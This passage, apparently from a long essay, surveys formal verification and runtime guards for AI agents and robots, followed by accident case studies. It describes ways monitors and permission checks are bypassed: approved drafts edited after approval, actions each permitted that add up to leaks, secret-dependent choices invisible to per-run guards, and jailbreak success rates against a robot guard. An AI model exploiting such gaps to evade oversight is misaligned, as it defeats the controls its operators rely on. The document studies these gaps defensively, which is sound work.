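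Listing more states and transitions would not by itself have revealed the flaw. The original standard had no formal description of the phone's states, but a later amendment supplied one, which Vanhoef simplifies to four states and a few transitions. One transition leads from the last state back to the one before it whenever a valid third message arrives. Anyone could see this transition, and the designers had included it to handle lost messages. To recognize it as a flaw, a reader had to know that installing a key resets the packet number and that the encryption depends on never installing the same key twice.

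*Falling through the KRACKs* puts part of the blame on closed standards meetings and on documents that outside researchers found hard to obtain. The post argues for more formal verification, with machines checking the connected parts and the code itself. Later work supports this. Researchers built a model that joined the handshakes to the encryption and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The model exhibited the key reinstallation attacks when it had no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that suitable countermeasures ruled out the attacks in the model. But by then they knew what to look for. Vanhoef and Piessens, who had found the first attack, did not foresee every variant. In *Release the Kraken* (2018), they reported further ways to reinstall keys, including one that combined two kinds of message, and concluded that prevention was "harder than expected".

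### AI-written proofs in 2026

For decades, proofs took so much work that people wrote them for only a few critical programs, but AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

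The project took its specifications from fuzz tests, so nobody had to invent them. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library millions of varied inputs and checks for crashes. Each of the 239 tests became a statement that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. An input of 64 MB has 512 million bits, so the number of possible inputs the proofs cover has more than 150 million digits.

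The guarantee has limits besides input size. It applies only to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. It covers only the parts of each library that the tests call. EconoTimes notes that it does not rule out other kinds of bug. A library that swaps left and right when it unpacks a medical image would pass, as long as it exits normally.

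Richer properties can be proved when somebody has already written down what a program should do. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. A failed proof can be as useful as a finished one. The report says that the attempt to prove the libraries safe exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes.

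Researchers are already overcoming some of the limits. x86 processors are far more common than RISC-V ones, but their instructions are harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust the compiler. But every proof still covers a system only down to some layer. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which the verified program ran.

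### Specifications as the new bottleneck

If proofs are easy to produce, the scarce skill may be deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Ammann makes a similar point in ARIA's plan, but Tolmach and Klaus add evidence of what can go wrong when AI writes the specifications as well.

One test of autoformalizers, AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into statements for a proof checker, deliberately included the false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated the step but made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable, because anything follows from an assumption that cannot be true. Every property holds of a model with contradictory assumptions for the same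 reason.

Measurements suggest that such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading models' formal descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code. Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. It essentially reproduced the textbook version of Raft, which had little to do with Etcd's code. In another study, the proof checker accepted 89.5 percent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

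Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the view that expert specification is scarce. The evidence still supports them for properties that go beyond "does not crash". The Wi-Fi case also supports them, because its proofs were correct and the problem was which properties had been proved. But their argument is weak for crashes, because almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash, and the fuzz tests already included that requirement. When proofs take little effort, people can also improve their specifications by trying several versions and seeing which ones fail.

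In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. A person can easily confirm a bug report, but a proof covers every case, and a mistake in one definition can undermine all of it. Readers used to trust that the people who wrote proofs had chosen meaningful properties, because those people spent years on the work and staked their reputations on it. When an AI system can produce a proof in an afternoon, the effort behind it is no longer evidence that the property is meaningful.

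### Can any finite specification capture harm?

Some researchers hold that better specifications will never be good enough. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. Let O be the truth about whether an outcome is harmful, and let H(O) be the uncertainty about it, in bits. The mutual information I(O; S) is the number of bits by which a specification S reduces this uncertainty. Young's theorem states that if harm is ambiguous or depends on context, then

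I(O; S) < H(O).

Information theory guarantees only that I(O; S) is at most H(O). The two are equal if the specification settles every case, so the strict inequality amounts to assuming that no specification does. That assumption is plausible for harm in general, a concept that Young points out medicine has debated for millennia. But it fails for narrow harms. If harm means only that the gate touches a person, and a pressure strip along the gate detects every touch, a rule that refers to the strip settles every case.

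The inequality also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harms. Suppose half of all possible actions are harmful, so that H(O) is 1 bit. A cautious specification forbids every harmful action and a fifth of the harmless ones, which gives I(O; S) ≈ 0.61 bits. A lenient one allows every harmless action but also one harmful action in fifty, which gives about 0.93 bits. The cautious specification is safe, because it prevents all the harm, even though it is incomplete in Young's sense. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned, but the lenient specification scores higher on this measure despite allowing some harm.

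*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that perfectly safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a rule safely would require examples that mark its boundaries in every context, and that producing those examples would require the list people could not write. Yao concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical in the traditional engineering sense.

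Yao assumes that people must be able to state a rule completely before they can supply enough examples of it. But people often recognize harm that none of their rules mention, and a cautious system can refuse whatever its examples leave unclear. Yao's conclusion is also too broad. The ACAS Xu networks for drones are learned systems that perform a safety-critical task, and Bak and Tran proved that, under stated assumptions, a modified version avoids collisions for a range of speeds. Yao makes a stronger point in warning that nobody can demonstrate perfect safety in an open world by collecting examples.

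Harm is hard to specify because it depends on people and circumstances outside the state space, and because people do not fully agree on what counts as harm. Having finitely many states does not cause this difficulty. The sixteen-row gate has twelve combinations of mode and position, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible lists of banned combinations. If harm depended only on mode and position, one of those lists would be exactly right.

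A partial specification can still exclude the harms it covers. The proofs for the 123 libraries rule out a class of errors that attackers exploit, even if the code has other faults. Requiring that a phone never reinstall a key in use prevents the attack on Wi-Fi, though it doesn't address weak passwords. These examples are strong evidence that incomplete specifications are useful, but they don't support premise 5, which requires the property to exclude all harm.

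The reply is also weaker when a program optimizes hard within the rules. Suppose the designer of the three-state gate keeps the reward for finished closings and adds a ban on more than ten closings an hour. The program obeys the ban, which removes most of the wear on the motor. But the policy that earns the most reward is now to close the gate exactly ten times an hour, even when nobody is there.

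Young's remedy is to limit a machine's speed, force and reach with hardware that does not depend on its software. On a gate, this could be a clutch that slips before the gate presses hard enough to injure anyone. The clutch protects a hand at the trailing edge, a child below the beam and people in situations that no designer imagined, because injuring any of them would take force. It does not help an ambulance crew waiting outside a gate that stays shut.

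## AI agents confined to a finite set of permitted steps

AI agents are models that act through tools such as email accounts and databases. A language model has far too many states to list, so developers put a small program around it that controls which steps it may take, and engineers can check that program exhaustively. The idea is similar to a clutch that slips before a gate can hurt anyone, whatever the gate's software does.

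### An email agent with four steps

In this invented example, a language model answers a company's email. It can read an incoming message, draft a reply and send it. A person can approve the draft. The program that carries out these steps has four states and starts in idle. Each cell of the table gives the next state, or "refused" if the program does not carry out the step and stays in its current state.

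| State | Read | Draft | Approve | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | read | refused | refused | refused |
| read | read | drafted | refused | refused |
| drafted | read | drafted | approved | refused |
| approved | read | drafted | refused | idle |

Reading a new message discards any draft. Only a person can take the approve step, and the program sends the stored draft unchanged. Nothing goes out without approval, for these reasons:

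1. The Send column says "refused" in every row but the last, so the program sends only in state approved.
2. Only one cell leads to state approved, the one in which a person approves a draft.
3. Reading, drafting and sending all lead out of state approved. The draft therefore cannot change between approval and sending, and each approval allows only one message.

The proof covers runs of any length and does not depend on the model, so the result would still hold if the company installed a more capable model or even one trained to misbehave. It requires only that every message goes through this program and that the model cannot alter the program or press the approve button.

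A small change to the table can let the agent send an unapproved message. Suppose a designer lets the agent correct typing errors in an approved reply, so that drafting in the approved state no longer cancels the approval. The agent can then read, draft, approve, draft and send, delivering text that nobody has approved. A check that every send comes after an approval would still pass. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a permission system that ties each approval to one stored message. The system rejects an edited version, and even a newly generated message with identical wording.

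The table covers the agent's steps but not the text it writes. Suppose a customer asks how late she can cancel a booking, and the model drafts "You can cancel free of charge until Friday" when the deadline is Wednesday. A busy employee approves the reply and the program sends it. The customer loses her money even though every step follows the table. The state "drafted" stands for all possible drafts, true or false. This abstraction is sound for proving the order of steps, but it cannot be used to prove anything about how a message affects its reader.

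Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can confirm that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer judged correctly. *Lean4Agent* (2026) extends proofs to the content of the model's steps by stating what must be true before and after each one. These proofs rely on the model performing each step correctly, which is in doubt.

### Checking a workflow graph

Many agent frameworks let programmers write such a program as a workflow graph, in which nodes are steps and edges are the permitted moves between them. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, works this way. Its planning component moves between analysing the problem and consulting an engineer, and hands over a plan only after the engineer approves it.

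*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts these graphs from code written in four frameworks and checks them. To check whether a person always reviews a sensitive step, the tool deletes every human node and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the sensitive step, some path avoids the review. In the email agent, deleting the approve step leaves only idle, read and drafted reachable, and none of these states allows sending. A simpler check for whether the graph contains any human node would pass a workflow in which urgent messages skip the review.

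These checks take about a tenth of a second for a graph of 5,000 nodes. Among 18 sample workflows, the tool found that five had structural defects and ten had no human step. In one email workflow, the agent drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no way to send them. Xavier and colleagues wrote the samples themselves and included typical mistakes, so the figures do not measure how common such defects are in practice.

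Premises 3 and 5 can both fail here. For one framework, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so the extracted graph can misdescribe the real program. One sample rule, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so a workflow that deploys new software first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it.

### Permission rules and solvers

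Permission rules determine whether a particular request is allowed. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes Cedar, a language in which a policy is a finite set of "permit" and "forbid" rules about who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. The combined effect of these rules may be hard to understand even when each rule is easy to read.

A solver can prove what the rules imply by searching for a request that breaks the desired property. Suppose the company relaxes its email policy so that the agent may send a message if a person has approved it or if all its recipients work at the company. The company still wants no unapproved message to reach an outsider. The solver looks for values that satisfy

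(approved ∨ inside) ∧ ¬approved ∧ ¬inside,

where "inside" means that every recipient works at the company. No values do, so the property holds for every possible message. If a colleague then adds a rule that permits messages to any company mailing list, the solver finds a counterexample: an unapproved message to a list with an outside member.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) announced a tool of this kind for rules in its Common Expression Language. AI agents now write such rules, and Google warns that an agent may write rules that fit the existing tests but fail on other inputs. NVIDIA offers a prover that checks whether an agent's permissions stay within the operator's limits. Before a user approves a program written by an agent, the small open-source tool ClauZ3 can check properties such as whether the program will email anyone other than Bob.

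Permissions that an agent can use up are harder to reason about, because widening one can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task that may delete files A and B once each. The system searches a list of permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The list contains one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, and the agent then deletes A first, that deletion uses up the widened permission. The agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

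One system checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of steps that the old one did. On 51 revisions written for the experiment, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. The check shows whether an agent is still allowed to do its earlier work, not whether the new policy is safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two would pass because it preserves every old sequence, even though it also allows a second email.

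### Computing a shield

A fixed table works for the email agent because whether a step is acceptable depends only on the steps before it. In physical control, it also depends on what could happen next. A car approaching a cliff has to brake while it is still on safe ground. A shield is a program that looks ahead in this way and blocks a learned controller's action if it could make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work by Bloem and others.

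One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. A learning program tries to save energy without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The shield is computed in five steps:

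1. Write the safety rule as an automaton that enters an error state when something breaks the rule.
2. Write a second automaton, a sound finite abstraction of how the water level can change.
3. Combine the two into a game between the environment, which picks the next water level, and the controller, which opens or closes the valve. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Mark the error states as lost. Then mark any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no way to avoid a lost state. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
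5. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that avoid lost states whatever the environment does.

If the starting state is unmarked, the controller always has at least one permitted action. For the tank, the shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could lower the level by 3 litres. Between these limits, the learner is mostly free to choose.

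Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. Neither proof depends on how the learner works, so both results hold even if the learner is a neural network that nobody understands.

Both proofs depend on the abstraction, which has the same role as the world model in Guaranteed Safe AI. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can put 102 litres into the tank. The controller has to succeed only in environments that fit the abstraction, so the construction counts any departure from it as a win for the controller. Once the shield detects a departure, it permits every action, whereas an engineer would want it to raise an alarm or shut the valve.

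In a simulated driving task, a car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. In an underwater video game, the shield prevented all violations of two rules and left the score about the same. Computing the shields for the driving and tank tasks took two seconds or less. Later research covers more changeable settings. For example, *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers rules with adjustable parameters. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes systems that calculate where a robot could end up and discard a language model's plan if any of those places is unsafe.

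### Results on robots

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested a guard called RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose plans came from the language model GPT-4o. A second language model, which users cannot prompt, uses the robot's current map to turn general rules such as "do not harm humans" into temporal logic formulas about specific places and people. An automaton then checks each plan against the formulas, and the guard replaces any plan that fails.

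In simulation, the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard got the robot to carry out 92.3 percent of harmful requests without the guard and 2.3 percent with it. With the guard in place, the rate reached 5.2 percent when attackers could see its internal state. The robot completed every harmless task both with and without the guard, but only ten were tested.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. In some tests, the guard had to classify a hammer as a possible weapon. The guard also needs an accurate map. When somebody told the robot to run into a person, the guard had no rule against it until the robot had found a person and added them to the map. The finite automaton enforces the specification exactly, but premises 4 and 5 depend on the robot's perception and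 a language model's judgement.

### Results on agents that use tools

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Before each action, a solver checks whether it would break a rule, given the actions already taken. If it would, the model has to propose a different action. The table gives results for two leading models of 2025 on simulated customer service.

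| Model and task | Followed the rules: without Agent-C | With | Completed the task within the rules: without Agent-C | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The method's soundness theorem predicts the perfect scores, since Agent-C allows only actions that the solver accepts. The scores do not show that the rules were the right ones. The gains in completed tasks also need careful interpretation, because a run counts as a success only if it obeyed the rules, so an unguarded agent that did what the customer wanted but broke a rule along the way scores zero.

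Enforcement also slowed the agent. With the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, tasks took 44 percent longer than without a guard. On the airline tasks, that model completed 35.8 percent within the rules under Agent-C, less than the 38.7 percent under a looser rule system but more than the 17.3 percent with no guard.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found a similar pattern on three sets of tasks. Rules in ordinary software could enforce 74 percent of the stated safety and security requirements, and 95 percent of those needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already left. Task completion stayed the same or improved with these rules in place, perhaps because an agent whose action is refused can learn what went wrong while it can still try something else. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with violations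 from 52 to 20 percent on one set of tasks. Better models help a great deal, but a company that cannot tolerate even one leaked database needs software that makes the leaking action impossible.

Such rules work best for agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks and found that the few with checkable requirements all concerned agents for a particular field. A general assistant's permitted steps may include "run any command on this computer". A table that allows that step is finite and easy to check, but it excludes very little.

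Broad rules can also block a lot of legitimate work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs, requiring prior approval for actions such as payments and deletions. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every risky type of action. For bank transfers, a more specific rule flagged only payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. It reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of harmless runs, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 79.2 to 70 percent. Nobody reran the agents, so these figures show how often a guard would step in, not how many tasks would fail.

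In a third collection of recordings, the general rules flagged only 23.6 percent of unsafe cases. Most of the harm there came from the content of the text, such as bad advice or false information, and the sequence of actions was not unusual.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose an agent answers questions about an anonymous staff survey. It is allowed to reveal a respondent's department, age or job title, because each fits many people, but all three together may identify one person. If the guard checks each answer separately, the agent can reveal all three over a week without any single answer breaking a rule. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that such violations need no attacker, because an agent can produce them during ordinary work.

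A rule that covers the whole sequence prevents this. For each respondent, the guard records which of the three facts it has released. There are eight possible combinations, and the guard refuses any answer that would complete the set. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies the same principle when it blocks network access after an agent has read sensitive files, even if the agent may do either alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls these violations cumulative, because a guard can recognise them only by relating an action to earlier ones.

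A sequence rule can work if three conditions hold. The forbidden pattern must show up in a finite run, as with any safety property. The guard must detect and record every step that counts towards the pattern, including answers given in other conversations. It must also be able to stop the last step before it takes effect. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that an agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each action passed its own check. A guard that tracked the combination of actions eliminated the problem.

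Some harms do not show up in any single run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The user could have the same free times in two different weeks. If Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers Tuesday. If it is a confidential interview, the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are acceptable, but the choice depends on the secret, so someone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview.

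The rule requires two runs with the same permitted information to lead to the same offer. It is a hyperproperty, meaning that it applies to sets of runs rather than to individual runs. Only a pair of runs can break it, so a guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation, however intelligent it is. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions when they judged them one by one, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

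None of the six guard systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. A developer could compare them before release by giving the assistant pairs of calendars that differ only in the secret. Because a language model's output is partly random, the developer would need many trials to distinguish a real dependence on the secret from chance. A stricter guard could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons, but it would also block harmless offers.

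The simplest remedy is to remove the reasons from the calendar before giving it to the model. No model's offers can then depend on those reasons, unless information about the interview reaches the model another way, such as through the user's email.

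## Accidents and failures in checked or fully specified controllers

Accident reports and flight records show which of the five premises have failed in practice, in controllers that engineers had checked, certified or fully specified. The strength of that assurance matters, because a failure in a controller that engineers had only tested is not evidence against proofs.

### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

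In May 1999, an AI system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe. Ground controllers gave it goals, and it generated the commands to achieve them. One component made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the executive, carried out the plans by running several tasks at once.

Two years before the flight, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks. The team searched it with Spin, the model checker that later exposed the missed pause command in the driverless vehicle Alice. The searches typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took 20 seconds at most.

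Tasks in the executive can lock a condition, such as the camera being on, so that no other task changes it. The team checked whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task that relies on a locked condition eventually stops if that condition fails anyway. They found five errors. Four broke one of these requirements, and the fifth only wasted time. The programmers said they would probably not have found these errors any other way.

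One of the errors was in a process that sleeps until something changes on board. Before sleeping, it compares two counters to see whether anything has changed since its last check. If a change occurs between this comparison and the moment the process falls asleep, the process misses it.

Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of 17 May. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that by about seven the next morning it had failed to switch off the ion engine as planned. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. Suppose task 1 waits for signal A, which only task 2 sends, and task 2 waits for signal B, which only task 1 sends. The deadlock then arises like this:

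1. Task 1 checks its counter, finds no new signal A and prepares to sleep until one arrives.
2. Before task 1 is asleep, task 2 sends signal A. No task is asleep yet, so the signal wakes nothing.
3. Task 2 goes to sleep until signal B arrives.
4. Task 1 goes to sleep, because it has already done its check.

Neither task can wake the other. The fix is to combine the check and the start of sleep into one uninterruptible step, as the Ames team had suggested for the error it found in 1997.

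More than 300 hours of testing on the flight testbed had not produced this deadlock, and neither had thousands of earlier races between the two tasks on the ground. Nayak and colleagues say that the testing did find over 800 bugs in six months. But this error appears only if an interruption falls between two neighbouring instructions. A model checker can find such an error because it tries an interruption at every possible moment, while testers do not control when interruptions occur.

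That same week, the Ames team tested whether its methods could have caught the error. The Remote Agent team handed over the code on Friday without saying where the fault was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines by reading, and a second group modelled them. By Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. People in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, so the exercise was not entirely blind.

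The earlier check found an error of the same form in different code. According to Havelund and colleagues, programmers wrote the code that failed in flight only after that check had ended. The check was meant to evaluate the method, and nobody had the resources to cover the whole executive. Pecheur therefore slightly overstates what it achieved by saying, in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, that verification had found the bug "two years ago".

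Premise 2 failed because nobody had listed the states of the part that deadlocked. The team had also simplified the code by hand for the check without proving that the model preserved all the code's errors, but this did no harm here.

The deadlock never endangered the probe, and a single command from the ground could switch Remote Agent off completely. The team wrote a fix, but the mission decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes for much the same reason. Even a change that removes a known error makes earlier test results less relevant. That Friday, Remote Agent flew a new six-hour scenario with the old code and met all its remaining objectives.

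### Braking rules on a wet runway in Warsaw

Airliners slow down after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air. In 1991, a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and the crash killed all 223 people on board. The designers of the Airbus A320 made both devices depend on signs that the aircraft had landed. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules:

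| Device | Condition, once the pilots have selected it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear legs carry at least 6,300 kg each, or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main landing-gear legs carry at least 6,300 kg each |

These rules are short enough to check by eye, like the gate's table. Their assurance came from certification by test and review.

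On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as the airline's manual advised. The tower gave them an outdated report of a wind from the right and slightly ahead. The wind had since turned, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, well over the limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter the expected crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first.

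| Seconds after first contact | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left wheels touch |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully open |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
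| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

For nine seconds the left landing gear leg carried too little weight. The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheel speed, was not met either, probably because the tyres were riding on a film of water from the start, which kept the wheels from spinning up. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed, and began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down.

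The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end of the runway and caught fire. The impact killed the training captain in the right-hand seat, and smoke killed a passenger who could not leave his seat. Another 51 people were seriously injured.

Without the delay, the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway. Between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, it slowed by about 1.92 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped in roughly 1,990 metres, about 40 metres before the end. This estimate is rough because brakes are less effective when the wings still carry much of the weight.

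The reversers and spoilers followed their rules exactly. The guarantee about outputs, that the reversers never open unless both legs carry enough weight, held throughout the landing. Premise 4 failed. The rules assume that an aircraft that has landed will soon press down both legs or spin up both sets of wheels. The same aircraft had made more than 6,700 flights, so this assumption must nearly always have been good enough.

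The rules also prevented braking devices from opening in the air but set no deadline for opening them on the ground, and the crew could not override them. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override, which could have helped at Warsaw but would have let other crews open the reversers in flight.

The software was only part of the cause. The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions and treated the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The flight displays showed the tailwind, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The manual did not give the extra runway length needed at the higher speed, and the airport's published description omitted the embankment.

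### Two false readings, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

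The Airbus A330's flight computers watch the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If it grows too large, the wings lose lift, so the computers lower the nose. Three independent units measure the angle, and the computers read all three 25 times a second. ATSB describes how they combined the readings:

1. Normally, use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast this value can change.
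2. If unit 1 or 2 strays too far from the middle one of the three readings, ignore the new readings and keep the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any unit stays too far from the middle reading for more than one second, reject it for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with unit 3 and without limiting the change. Then return to rule 1.

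The rules cope with most faults. If a unit jumps to a false value and stays there, rule 3 rejects it before rule 4 applies. A single short spike has no effect, because it ends before the 1.2 seconds are over. But two short spikes with the right spacing can get through:

| Time | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Value the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held by rule 2 |
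| 0.5 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26°, by rule 4 |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually towards 2.3° |

The length of the first spike in the table is invented, but the angles come from Airbus's reconstruction of the accident. Two protective functions reacted to the false 26-degree reading. One moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) by 4 degrees and the other by 6, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

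Engineers checked these rules thoroughly by the standards of the time, but not by proof. They wrote the requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the software from them automatically. They reviewed the design, analysed possible failures, and tested the system in simulators and in flight. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and separate teams wrote the software for each channel. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same flaw.

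A small exhaustive search could have found this flaw. A simplified model needs to record only whether unit 1's reading is true or false, how many samples of the 1.2-second hold remain (0 to 30) and how many false readings have come in a row (0 to 25), which gives at most 2 × 31 × 26 = 1,612 states. If the environment model allows a false reading at any moment, the search soon reaches a state in which rule 4 accepts a false reading. The shortest sequence leading to such a state is one false reading, 29 true ones and another false one.

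The same search would find nothing if the environment model allowed only lasting faults and single spikes. The result therefore depends on premise 4, which is the premise that failed. The measuring units are part of the flight computers' environment, and the ATSB concluded that the design and checking of the system did not fully account for frequent spikes from one unit. Airbus had considered two units failing in the same way at once, but judged it extremely improbable. The ACAS X proofs rest on the stronger assumption that sensors are always exact.

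Nobody established what triggered the false readings. The faulty unit probably attached one measurement's value to another's label. The ATSB knew of only three such episodes in 128 million hours of operation. It reports that Airbus redesigned the rules after the accident so that false data from any one unit could not affect them.

The accident was consistent with the aircraft's certification. Regulators allowed a failure with "hazardous" effects, one level below catastrophic, if it was expected less than once in 10 million flight hours. This was the only known case in over 28 million hours, so it was within the limit. Such a certificate supports a claim about how often harm will occur, which is weaker than the conclusion of the five-premise argument but easier to defend.

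### Fallbacks that made things worse

Driverless cars have fallback rules for situations they can't handle. A common one is to pull over and stop. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, this rule injured a woman who was already lying under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for the robotaxi company Cruise, reconstructed the sequence:

1. A car with a human driver struck the woman as she crossed the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi.
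2. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It came to a stop.
3. Its software classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of her.
4. The programmed response to a side impact was to leave the traffic lane, so the robotaxi started to pull over.
5. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One of its wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software took for a faulty sensor, and this made it stop.

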